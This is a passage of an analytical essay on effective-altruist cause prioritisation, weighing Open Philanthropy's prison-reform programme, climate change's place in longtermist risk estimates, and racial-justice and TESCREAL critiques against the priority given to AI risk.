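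AI could still have hurt prison reform indirectly, by leaving less money in the bucket for people alive today. If that bucket had been large enough to fill every funding gap at GiveWell's best charities, the bar would have fallen back towards 100x, and prison reform would have passed it. Money set aside for the long-term future may therefore have helped keep the bar high. To blame AI for this, a critic would have to show that the near-term bucket would otherwise have been hundreds of millions of dollars larger. *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* reports that Open Philanthropy had since raised its bar for global health and wellbeing again, which would have made it even harder for prison reform to qualify.

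### What happened to the money

Five other donors committed $39 million to Just Impact on top of the seed grant, including $30 million from one anonymous giver, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021). This brought the total to $89 million, or about $25 million a year over three and a half years, which matched the old programme's annual budget. If the other donors' money was meant for the same period and was new to the field, the exit did not initially reduce funding for prison reform.

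The seed money was due to run out around the spring of 2025. Robinson and Berger had left open the possibility of further support. If neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else replaced its share, prison reform lost about $14 million a year just as the federal government was withdrawing grants from many groups in the field.

When Just Impact began, Cockburn could point to successes from the earlier programme. Open Philanthropy gave the Florida Rights Restoration Coalition its first grant in 2016, and two years later the coalition won a ballot measure that restored voting rights to people with criminal convictions. In Los Angeles, campaigners passed Measure R, which strengthened oversight of the sheriff's department and supported alternatives to jail. Inside Philanthropy also reports that Voice of the Experienced, a New Orleans group, won several policy changes after receiving a grant larger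 than its annual budget. Cockburn stressed that the Florida coalition's leader had been working for years before she funded him, so it is hard to tell how much the grants contributed.

### An outsider's estimate

The best-known criticism of the programme is that Open Philanthropy funded it for too long. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), Sempere, a forecaster, agrees that the United States locks up a much larger share of its people than most countries do, but thinks the funder could have seen sooner that the work was a poor use of money. By his count, Open Philanthropy gave $200 million, including the seed grant, and committed half of that after its 2019 essay said that GiveWell's charities were hard to beat.

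His main model covers reform of the whole system. He assumes that spending $2–20 billion has a 1–10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25–75%, and of doing so 5 to 50 years sooner than it would otherwise happen. He counts a year in prison as a loss of between 0.2 and 6 healthy years, with the upper end reflecting the possibility that prison may be much worse than not being alive. A second model covers the campaign to close Rikers Island, a large and notorious jail in New York.

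| Use of the money | Cost per healthy year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $245 | $90–$800 |
| Cash (GiveDirectly) | $690 | $160–$2,700 |
| Closing Rikers | $837 | $200–$19,000 |
| Reforming the whole system | $8,160 | $1,300–$290,000 |

Sempere first published much worse averages for prison reform, $76,000 per healthy year gained for the whole system and $5,000 for Rikers. Readers pointed out that he had averaged separate costs per healthy year instead of dividing total cost by total healthy years. If one $1 million campaign gains 1,000 healthy years and another gains 10, together they cost about $2,000 per healthy year, but the average of their separate costs ($1,000 and $100,000) is $50,500. The corrected figures put the Rikers campaign almost level with cash transfers in cost-effectiveness.

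In Sempere's model, a prisoner loses about 1.9 healthy years on average for each year in prison. His estimates therefore imply that reforming the whole system costs about $15,000 per prison-year averted, 300 times what the 1,000x bar allows. Closing Rikers costs about $1,600 per jail-year averted, 16 times what the bar allows. Cockburn's 250x implies that reform costs about $200 per prison-year averted, so Sempere's figure is about 75 times hers.

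Most of that gap comes from how likely political campaigns are to succeed. A commenter who had volunteered on prison campaigns, and had received Open Philanthropy funding, noted that the American incarceration rate fell by 20% between 2008 and 2019. He would have expected a campaign with a quarter of Sempere's budget to be five times as likely to succeed. That would make reform 20 times cheaper, at about $400 per healthy year, which is between the figures for bednets and cash. Sempere replied that if the rate would have fallen anyway, the campaigns deserve no credit for it.

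The same commenter then tried to allow for this. He assumed that advocacy causes half of all policy change, that Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the field's money, and that a further 20% fall lasting ten years was 50% likely. He estimated a cost of about $1,000 per healthy year. However, Open Philanthropy's budget was a tenth of the roughly $250 million a year that it estimated donors spent on reducing adult incarceration. Using that share raises the cost to about $2,500.

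Another commenter evaluates policy campaigns for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to start new charities. The organisation expects a new group to spend $1–1.5 million for a 10–50% chance of changing a policy, so Sempere's figure of billions looked far too high to him. Sempere replied that such charities look for easy targets, such as tobacco taxes in Mongolia, whereas few voters want to help felons.

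The Rikers figure seems the fairer guide to what a careful funder could achieve, because a funder can choose its campaigns and doesn't have to pay to reform the whole system. By that figure, a healthy year costs a little over three times as much as it does with bednets, close to the fourfold gap that Cockburn reported. Both figures suggest that good prison campaigns do less per dollar than bednets, but not hundreds of times less. Sempere concedes that only a small part of the programme had as clear a path to results as Rikers did.

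A member of Open Philanthropy's staff responded to the charge that it had stayed too long by saying that the programme's budget had been steady at about $25 million a year. Spending only seemed to jump in 2019, he said, because the website records the full value of a multi-year grant at the start. He defended the slow exit on the grounds that some grantees had turned down larger grants for fear that the funder would suddenly change its priorities, and that good candidates won't lead a programme that may vanish. These are sensible reasons for a gradual exit, but Sempere still wondered why the funder had made so many long grants in the months after the essay.

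### Whether fewer prisoners means more crime

These prices all hold only if releasing people does not cause enough crime to cancel the benefit. Roodman reviewed about three dozen studies for Open Philanthropy around the time it hired Cockburn, looking at three ways prison could affect crime outside its walls. The prospect of a sentence may deter people, and people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it. After release, prison may reduce crime by having reformed people, or increase it by damaging their job prospects and having introduced them to other criminals.

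Roodman found that longer sentences deter very little crime. Two studies suggested that making sentences 10% longer cuts crime by about 1%, but he doubted even that after reanalysing their data. Locking people up does prevent crime while they are inside. After California reduced confinement for less serious offences in 2011, he estimates that each prison-year avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes. But in four of the five studies that followed people long enough, increased crime after release at least cancelled out the reduction during imprisonment. In Washington, DC, drug defendants assigned harsher judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years as those assigned more lenient ones, although they had spent more of that time locked up. Roodman concluded that modest cuts in American imprisonment have roughly no net effect on crime.

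Roodman was working for an organisation that had already decided to fund reform, and he acknowledged that his conclusion might be biased or appear so. He therefore also made the best case against himself, keeping the studies that favour prison and dropping his criticisms of them. On those assumptions, each prison-year averted causes $22,000 to $92,000 worth of crime, against benefits of $92,000. At the lower figure, the net benefit is $70,000, still more than the $50,000 that Open Philanthropy used. At the higher figure, the net benefit is zero, so a grant wouldn't be justified however little it cost. Roodman considers the higher figure less reliable because it comes from surveys asking people what they would pay to cut crime by 10%, and most people don't know how much crime there is near them.

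He obtained or reconstructed the data for eight of the studies, found significant problems in seven, and reinterpreted four, which is a good reason to trust him more than most reviewers. Sempere objects that the studies measure small changes over a few years, while the prospect of lighter sentences might slowly make crime more attractive over a generation. This objection matters for someone who hopes to cut the prison population by three quarters, but much less for the 10% cut that Open Philanthropy set as its near-term goal in 2014.

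### What the price leaves out

Prison also harms people outside it. Open Philanthropy reported that about 2.7 million American children had a parent behind bars in 2010, or a little over one child for each prisoner. If a parent's absence makes a child's year 10% worse, and a year in prison is half as bad as a year of life lost, then counting the children raises the value of averting a prison-year by about a quarter. That is worth including, but it can't close a fourfold gap, and a full comparison would also have to count the grief of families who lose a child to malaria. Sempere left out such effects on both sides because he guessed that those of malaria are at least as large.

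The price per prison-year also leaves out some victories. Open Philanthropy measured success by the fall in incarceration, so the Florida voting measure counted only if it later led to shorter sentences. A change in sentencing law counts, but its value depends on how long it lasts. If a campaign frees 1,000 people a year for 20 years instead of five, each prison-year costs a quarter as much. Cockburn's programme could have passed the 1,000x bar if its reforms lasted four times as long as her estimate assumed.

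Political backlash, which Sempere did not include, works in the other direction. A commenter pointed out that if a campaign has, say, a 25% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit falls by half. Open Philanthropy had counted on support from both parties, but one commenter thought that the consensus had faded by about 2020 as crime rose. Another complained that some grantees were openly partisan, citing Color of Change, which received $2.5 million and listed dismantling right-wing "infrastructure" among its aims. A member of the grants team replied that the money was restricted to prosecutorial reform and a campaign around the film *Just Mercy*. But that restriction wouldn't stop opponents from associating prison reform with the left.

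Finally, the price is calculated as if prison were a misfortune, like a disease. One commenter on Sempere's review pointed out that guards and officials inflict much of the harm on purpose, and that most people find this worse than equal harm from natural causes. Another replied that most people also think criminals deserve punishment. But that reply doesn't cover people awaiting trial, who haven't been convicted, or prisoners whom guards beat or rape, which is not part of any sentence.

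On Cockburn's figures, someone who thinks the injustice makes a year of wrongful imprisonment four times as bad as an equal amount of suffering from malaria should rate prison reform as highly as bednets. On Sempere's figures, it would have to be about 3.4 times as bad for a campaign like Rikers to match bednets, and about 33 times as bad for reform of the whole system to match them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many people believe they owe more to their fellow citizens, and that it should arguably give such views some weight when dividing its money between moral outlooks. But it was sceptical of these views and gave them no weight in its formula.

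## Climate change in longtermist risk estimates

Longtermists rank climate change below AI because they think it is much less likely to end civilisation, and because far more people and money are already devoted to it. They do so even though its effects will last. According to 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a metre of sea-level rise over the next century would become ten metres over the next 10,000 years. Open Philanthropy dropped prison reform because a dollar does more good in poor countries than in the United States, but that argument doesn't apply to climate change, which will hurt the world's poorest people most.

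### Ord's odds

In 2020 Ord published a table of his personal odds that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he gave no new numbers but said which way each risk had moved.

| Danger | Odds in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
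| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Since these are odds of existential catastrophe, a disaster that killed billions would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that readers should trust only the order of magnitude. He usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so his "1 in 1,000" for climate change could stand for anything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, and his "1 in 10" for AI for anything from about 3% to 32%. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times the risk from climate change. Rounding alone couldn't reverse their order, so a critic who wants to reverse it has to dispute the judgments behind the estimates.

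Ord lowered his view of climate risk for two reasons. First, the world is no longer heading for the highest of the four emissions paths that scientists commonly used, and is now between the lowest two. Second, very high climate sensitivity now looks less likely. Climate sensitivity is roughly how much the planet warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Without feedbacks such as changes in cloud cover, the planet would warm by about 1.2°C. With them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to give a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C. It has since narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C and thinks it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C.

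Ord points out that only the first of these changes, lower emissions, made the world safer. The second showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Lower emissions are also an argument for climate work, because they are partly due to people who treated the problem as urgent.

### How hot it could get

80,000 Hours expects warming of about 2–3°C by 2100 under current policies. John Halstead reached a similar estimate in a long report he wrote as research for MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He put the most likely warming at 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. According to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted his work.

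To test whether climate change could kill everyone, 80,000 Hours assumes that people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever extract, nearly 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. The most likely result would be about 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C. One study suggests that the clouds shading much of the ocean could then break up and add another 8°C, though many scientists think its model is too simple. 80,000 Hours combines these possibilities into a worst case of about 13°C.

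At that temperature, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in today's temperate regions. One expert told 80,000 Hours that drought and failing agriculture would probably kill hundreds of millions of people. Even so, much of the Earth's land would stay habitable, and most of it would stay dry even if all the polar ice eventually melted and raised the sea by about 80 metres. 80,000 Hours concludes that the chance of climate change directly causing extinction is below 1 in a million. Halstead struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000.

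Halstead also points out that the planet has been as much as 17°C warmer several times without runaway heating killing all life. This is good evidence that warming won't make Earth like Venus, but weaker evidence that civilisation would survive, because civilisation depends on crops and the animals of those periods did not. He acknowledges that climate change did accompany ecological disasters before the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago, and discusses the theory that conditions peculiar to those earlier periods explain the difference.

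MacAskill's book contains the best-known statement of this view. In Radical Philosophy, Crary calls his best guess that some people would survive 15°C of warming "chillingly casual" and accuses him of using climate science selectively. She also cites Ord's remark that 13°C would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours says in a note that its reasons for expecting humanity to survive 13°C also apply to 15°C.

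These sources are less independent than they look. MacAskill's book draws on Halstead's research, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for commenting on its climate profile and recommends his work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams. The claim about direct extinction doesn't depend on them, however, because 80,000 Hours reports that most scientists consider direct extinction close to impossible.

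### Harvests and incomes

In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours argues against the less extreme fear that failing harvests and falling incomes will cause civilisation to collapse. With 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18% because the growing season would be longer. Maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, which could cause famine there. But crop yields have tripled since 1961, even though the world warmed by 1–1.5°C. If they triple again and climate change then reduces them by 30%, they would be 2.1 times today's level.

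The guide treats income in the same way. The most pessimistic estimate it cites, from a network of central banks, is that 3°C of warming would cut world output by more than 30% by 2100. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people will be about six times richer than we are, and a 30% loss would leave them 4.2 times richer.

These calculations assume that past progress continues, but their conclusions would hold with slower progress. Yields would have to rise by only 43% to make up for a 30% loss, and average incomes would have to grow by only about 0.5% a year. So the guide makes a good case that warming alone won't leave the average person poorer than today.

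That is a weak test of how much climate change matters. Anyone deciding whether to cut emissions should compare a world that is six times richer with one that is 4.2 times richer, and the difference is larger than the whole of today's economy. The 30% loss also goes with 3°C of warming, at the upper end of what 80,000 Hours considers likely, so it isn't a worst case for the climate. (Halstead prefers models that put the loss at around 5% even with 4°C, though he says that they leave out tipping points.)

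Averages also don't show how much the worst-affected people will suffer. Halstead concedes that many low- and middle-income countries have never had sustained growth, and that climate change could leave a significant fraction of them worse off than today. Extra wheat from Canada will help people in those countries only if they can buy it or someone gives it to them. The 80,000 Hours profile cites an IPCC warning that, without dramatic cuts in emissions, up to 183 million more people in low-income countries will be undernourished by 2050.

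### What the critics object to

Crary's main objection is to longtermists' priorities, not their temperature estimates. She thinks it is perverse to care so much whether warming would kill everyone or "only" billions. As she reads MacAskill and Ord, this question leads them to treat the deaths and displacement that climate change is already causing as relatively unimportant.

Longtermists can answer the first part by saying that someone can ask whether a disaster would leave survivors without being indifferent to the dead, just as a doctor can ask whether an epidemic will reach another city. Whether anyone survives matters enormously to longtermists, for the reason Parfit gave when he compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. Crary rejects the arithmetic behind that comparison, so evidence about the climate can't settle this part of the dispute.

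The second part of her objection is harder to dismiss. A ranking by existential risk puts almost no weight on preventing a famine that would kill ten million people, because humanity would recover. That is fine in a list of existential risks, but misleading when someone uses the list to say which problems matter most.

Luke Kemp and colleagues made a different complaint in *Climate Endgame* (2022), that researchers had neglected the worst cases. Longtermists partly agree. 80,000 Hours says most climate research doesn't cover extreme risks or their interaction with other threats. Halstead says there is essentially no literature on many of the things he had to estimate, including how climate change might contribute to war between major powers. But he disagrees that researchers have neglected high temperatures, and has said that critics usually accuse the research on impacts of paying too much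 attention to the highest emissions path.

If the evidence is thin, the estimates should be cautious. Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, and he struggles to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000. If there is a 1% chance that his approach is badly wrong and the true risk is 1%, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess. So even someone who thinks Halstead's work is excellent should use a higher estimate than his. But even a hundredfold increase would leave the risk from climate change far below Ord's estimate for AI.

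Crary also objects that MacAskill and Ord consider only remedies within the present economic system, such as clean energy, geoengineering and agreements between governments. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she calls this empty because the remedy he offers is donating to effective charities. If she is right that only deep social change will work, estimates based on better technology may overstate what a donation can achieve. The record so far gives some support to both sides. Emissions in Europe and North America have fallen as clean energy became cheaper, but 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the average world price on a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2018 was minus $10.49 once fossil fuel subsidies are included.

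### Climate change and war

Most longtermists who worry about climate change see it as an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk indirectly. For example, drought could worsen tension over Kashmir between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Migration or a sharp economic shock might make great powers less willing to cooperate on preventing pandemics or controlling AI. Crary argues that it isn't clear why an indirect route to catastrophe should make climate change less urgent than AI, and she is right if climate change and AI are equally likely to lead to catastrophe.

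80,000 Hours guesses that climate change poses an indirect extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000, at least a hundred times the direct risk. Another version of its profile gave 1 in 1,000. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, defended the lower number. He put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. If climate change is responsible for 1% of that, it adds only about 1 in 100,000. He thought its share was probably much less than 10%, and that his figure of 1 in 10,000 allowed for other ways climate change could add to the risk.

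The existential risk that climate change adds through war is the product of two numbers that nobody knows. The first is how much climate change raises the chance of a great-power war this century. The second is how much existential risk such a war would add, including the risk from weapons that countries build during or after it.

| Climate change raises the chance of war by | War adds 1 point of existential risk | Adds 10 points | Adds 30 points |
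|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 points | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

80,000 Hours' estimate corresponds to the most optimistic figure here, 0.01%. With the middle values, climate change contributes 0.5%, five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. In the worst case, it also exceeds his estimate for pandemics, but not his 10% for AI. To reach 10%, climate change would have to account for three fifths of the 1 in 6 total existential risk in his table.

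The dispute over climate change's rank is partly a dispute about AI, because a lower estimate of AI risk can change the order. Hilton put AI risk at about 1%, and three of the nine figures are higher. Greaves and MacAskill assumed 0.1% for their calculation, and six of the nine are higher. So a person who thinks AI risk is modest and great-power war very dangerous could reasonably rank climate change first.

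Longtermists reply that other dangers are risk factors as well. A pandemic can raise tension between countries, and advanced AI could set off an arms race, so a comparison that counts the indirect effects of climate change has to count those of other dangers too. 80,000 Hours says that climate change would need to be a much larger risk factor than the others to make up for its lower direct risk, and doubts that it is.

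They also argue that it is better to work on a risk directly than to reduce it by working on climate change. Halstead thinks that someone who fears war between great powers should work on relations between them instead of on emissions. He finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of a war between the United States and China or Russia, though he thinks it could play a larger part in conflicts involving India.

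This is usually good advice, but 80,000 Hours says in a note that working on an underlying cause makes sense when it is making many problems worse at once. If many of a company's products are failing for different reasons, for example, the manager might do better to fix the company's culture than to repair each product. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change doesn't fit this description because there aren't many ways for humanity to go extinct. Yet in its own profile, it describes climate change worsening the risks of nuclear war, bioterrorism and badly managed AI, which are most of the ways it takes seriously. The better reason to doubt that the exception applies is that a donor can change the climate only very slightly.

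### Three separate claims

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction, that it is less important than AI, and that an extra dollar does less good when spent on it than on AI. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it doesn't establish the other two.

Hardly anyone thinks malaria is unimportant just because it will never end civilisation. If we count only deaths this century, a certainty that climate change kills 100 million people is as bad as a 1.2% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive. A certainty that it kills a billion is worse than a 10% chance of that AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks a billion climate deaths extremely unlikely even in the worst 1% of scenarios. But for someone who ignores later generations and puts AI risk at 1% or less, climate change could easily be the bigger problem. To conclude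 that climate change matters less than AI because it is less likely to end civilisation, a longtermist has to add that losing all future generations would be far worse than even a very large number of deaths.

The third claim is about marginal value, which is also the basis of the ranking in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). In its climate profile, the organisation says it hopes more people overall will work on climate change, even though it steers its own readers towards other problems.

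According to 80,000 Hours, climate finance totals about $1.6 trillion a year, including $6–10 billion from philanthropy. Its climate profile compares an older total of $640 billion with $10–50 million for reducing AI risk, a ratio of at least about 13,000 to 1. That comparison is badly out of date. If AI safety now receives about $2 billion a year from donors, total climate finance is about 800 times larger, and climate philanthropy is only three to five times larger.

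The relevant ratio depends on what the donor wants to fund. Money for another solar farm adds to the whole $1.6 trillion, but a campaign for better building codes or research on low-carbon cement may have much less existing funding. 80,000 Hours notes that cars produce only about four times as much carbon dioxide as cement does but receive far more than four times the attention. It also suggests that geothermal energy from hot rock might be a better choice than solar or wind, though too few people study it for anyone to know.

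We can roughly estimate the cost of saving a life through climate work from the cost of cutting emissions and the number of deaths they cause. 80,000 Hours says that halving one's personal emissions saves 2–10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that a well-chosen $10 donation could save more. That implies a cost of about $1–5 per tonne, whereas some popular methods cost $100 or more. If the world emits 33 billion tonnes a year for another 75 years, as it did from energy in 2018, the total will be about 2.5 trillion tonnes. If those emissions kill 100 million people, there is one death for every 25,000 tonnes.

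| Deaths from the 2.5 trillion tonnes | Cost per life at $1 a tonne | At $5 a tonne | At $100 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $25,000 | $125,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 billion | $2,500 | $12,500 | $250,000 |

The number of deaths is an assumption, and the low costs per life saved come from optimistic estimates of what campaigns and research achieve. The table also leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, although air pollution kills millions of people a year. With those caveats, a very good climate donation can save a life for close to the $3,000 it takes the best health charities to save a child, but only if climate change is extraordinarily deadly. If climate change kills 100 million people, saving a life this way costs at least eight times as much. An ordinary climate donation saves far fewer lives per dollar in either case.

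The earlier calculation put the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk at $1,200 if that risk is 10% and $12,000 if it is 1%, assuming $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk. These figures overlap with the lowest cost estimates for climate change. So someone who counts only deaths in this century can't be confident that the next dollar should go to AI, even though climate change receives trillions of dollars and almost certainly won't cause extinction.

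The result is much clearer if the goal is to reduce existential risk. At $1–5 per tonne, $1 billion prevents 200 million to 1 billion tonnes of emissions, or 0.008–0.04% of the century's total. If climate change contributes 0.5% of existential risk, as in the middle of the earlier table, and its contribution falls in proportion to emissions, the $1 billion lowers existential risk by at most 0.0002 percentage points. Under the assumptions that gave $1,200 per life, the same amount spent on AI lowers it by 0.01 points, at least 50 times as much. Spending on AI would still reduce risk five times as much if safety work were ten times less effective, but it would reduce risk less than climate spending if AI risk were also ten times lower.

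So longtermists have a good argument for giving the next dollar to AI, and it holds even if climate change is a far larger risk factor than 80,000 Hours thinks. But the argument depends on giving priority to the distant future, as well as on their factual claims about the climate. It also leaves out the duties that heavy emitters may owe to the people they harm.

### The electricity that AI uses

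80,000 Hours warns that a new technology that uses a lot of energy could reverse progress on emissions, and AI is an obvious candidate. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. Generating that electricity from gas, at roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 3.5 million tonnes, or about 0.01% of the world's energy emissions in 2018.

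At that rate, about 95 such data centres would add 1%. 80,000 Hours reports that production of AI chips is roughly doubling every year. If the number of these data centres also doubled every year, it would grow from 10 to 95 in a little over three years. More efficient chips would slow the growth in emissions, and nuclear or solar power could prevent most of it.

80,000 Hours also expects that advanced AI would make green energy much cheaper if people kept control of the AI. A climate campaigner who believes this has a reason to want AI safety work to succeed. But it would be unwise to postpone cutting emissions in the hope that AI will do it later, since the carbon dioxide released in the meantime will stay in the air for thousands of years. Campaigners in both causes might also support a rule that lets companies build large data centres only as fast as they can supply them with clean power.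 This would limit emissions and, where clean power is scarce, slow the growth of AI.

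## Racial justice and the claim that welfare sums miss it

Some critics call it racist to rank AI risk above the suffering around us, but they mean different things by that. Crary, writing in Radical Philosophy, focuses on who suffers when longtermists set aside disasters that humanity would survive. Climate change does most harm to Indigenous peoples and other groups with a long history of racial oppression, and that history left them so exposed. She says that a theory that makes its followers callous about such losses has "a racist strain". Her charge therefore doesn't depend on how any longtermists feel about other races.

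Longtermists give every life the same weight, but a rule that treats everyone alike can still harm one group far more than another. When a city closes its least profitable bus routes, it applies one rule to all passengers, but most of the harm falls on people who can't afford cars.

Longtermists reply that extinction would kill people of every race and most of the dead would not be white, since more than three quarters of the world's people live in Asia and Africa. On the assumptions under which saving a life from AI costs $1,200, a donor who counted only Asians and Africans would pay about $1,600 per life, roughly half what the best charities need to save a child. They add that most future people wouldn't be white either, so ignoring the future neglects far more non-white people than ignoring the present does. But this second argument will persuade only readers who already count lives that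 might never begin.

The reply works against the view that AI safety mainly protects white people, but it is weaker against the view that Americans have a special duty to Black Americans. There are about 48 million Black Americans, so on the same assumptions, saving one of their lives by reducing the risk from AI costs about $200,000.

### Surviving under whose rule

Humanity could also survive in a way that leaves most people unprotected. If a pandemic killed everyone except rich people in bunkers, nearly all of them white, the species would still have avoided extinction. Longtermists answer that nobody is proposing this, and that vaccines and safer AI protect people whatever their race. That is true of protection against an AI that nobody controls, because such an AI threatens everyone.

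A government that does control its AI could use it to keep a minority under constant surveillance. Longtermists don't ignore this danger, and 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled seizures of power almost level with loss of control. But they worry most about tyranny that lasts. Apartheid in South Africa lasted 46 years. If a government used AI to enforce a similar system for a century before collapsing, that would be terrible for everyone who lived under it, but it would hardly count as an existential risk.

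The people most likely to suffer under such a government are not prominent in the campaign for AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One protest is a small sample, but the article also argues that the field excluded the public by design. Its members hoped to persuade companies and officials quietly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But insularity was one of the main complaints in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes.

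The protesters' race doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, but it may affect which dangers they notice. People who have never had trouble with the police may not think to ask what a police department would do with a well-behaved AI system.

### A paragraph from 2013

Several critics quote the same paragraph from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), as evidence that longtermism values rich people's lives more highly. Beckstead begins with the example of curing a child's blindness. The child benefits most obviously, but her parents also gain free time, her school saves money, and she may grow up to be a more productive worker. Beckstead calls these further consequences ripple effects and argues that they could matter more than the original benefit if they continue for long enough.

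He then applies this to saving lives. "Richer countries have substantially more innovation, and their workers are much more economically productive," he writes, so saving someone there may have larger ripple effects. He therefore finds it more plausible than he once did that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, he came to think that ending the suffering of animals in factory farms mattered less than he had believed.

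By "important" he means only good or bad for the world overall, and he leaves aside questions of justice and special obligation. He also says that nobody knows how far ripple effects reach into the distant future, or whether they are good.

Crary argues that individual longtermists have deepened longtermism's racist strain, and cites Beckstead's paragraph as an example. She reports that he later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. She objects that he hasn't given up the reasoning behind the paragraph. Torres calls that reasoning white supremacist, and points out that many poor countries are poor because richer ones colonised and exploited them.

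Defenders answer that other things are never equal, because saving a life costs so much less in a poor country. Beckstead's career fits that answer. He had worked at GiveWell and had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which began by asking people to donate to charities that fight global poverty (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*).

The difference in cost would outweigh even a much harsher assumption than his, that the value of saving someone is proportional to their income. Using Open Philanthropy's figures of $34,000 for an average American and $290 for someone helped by GiveDirectly, the American would count 117 times as much. But saving an American costs over 300 times as much as saving a child through the best charities, so the donor would still do nearly three times as much good in the poor country.

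That defends the practical advice but not the principle. If a doctor had one dose of a drug and two dying patients, treating either would cost the same, and the argument would favour the richer one. The argument also makes a past injustice a reason for a new one. White Americans earn more than Black Americans on average, partly because of slavery and segregation, so it would favour saving white Americans.

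A longtermist can avoid this conclusion without giving up longtermism. Ripple effects include what people learn about how to treat each other, and a world that rescued the productive first might become crueller. Beckstead himself suggests improving the far future by spreading humanitarian values. The paragraph shows that someone who counts only consequences can reach an ugly conclusion from a guess about economics that nobody can check. But it doesn't explain why longtermists put AI first, since their calculation counts each life once, wherever the person lives.

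### Descent from eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the moral outlook behind much of this effort has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping sets of beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's account of a "second wave" of eugenics, based on hopes for new technology such as genetic engineering.

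Some of this history is undisputed. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Crary finds similar ambitions in current longtermists. She quotes Bostrom's suggestion that changing human biology may be key to avoiding existential catastrophe, and Ord's remark that preserving humanity as it is now for ever might "squander our legacy". She also mentions an anti-Black email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023, but says her objections don't rest on the records of individuals.

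Others doubt that the seven beliefs belong together. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label is informative, and criticises Gebru and Torres for treating very different people as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. The bundle includes people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Gebru and Torres reply that both camps use an imagined apocalypse or utopia to justify their aims, while current systems harm minorities.

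Even if every link in the history is correct, we can't infer from it whether AI is likely to kill people. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression. Researchers now use regression to measure racial discrimination in hiring and sentencing, and the fact that Galton invented it doesn't make it less reliable.

We can still use the history of these ideas to decide where to look for inherited assumptions. Some of the calculations that put AI first depend on descendants very unlike us. In the largest estimates of how many people will ever live, most of the population is conscious software, and someone who sees eugenics in the wish to replace ordinary human beings can refuse to count those lives. The restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people leaves them out. So does the calculation that counts only people now alive, and someone could accept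 that calculation without holding any of the seven beliefs.

### What an impartial total leaves out

Crary's argument about method is more ambitious, because it would defeat the ranking even if its defenders had no racial bias at all. It has four steps:

1. A wrong such as segregation lies partly in the relations between groups, and nobody can understand it without knowing how those relations arose and what keeps them going.
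2. Effective altruists compare outcomes from an impartial standpoint, where what matters is how well lives go, whoever did what to whom.
3. They therefore lose sight of what makes segregation wrong.
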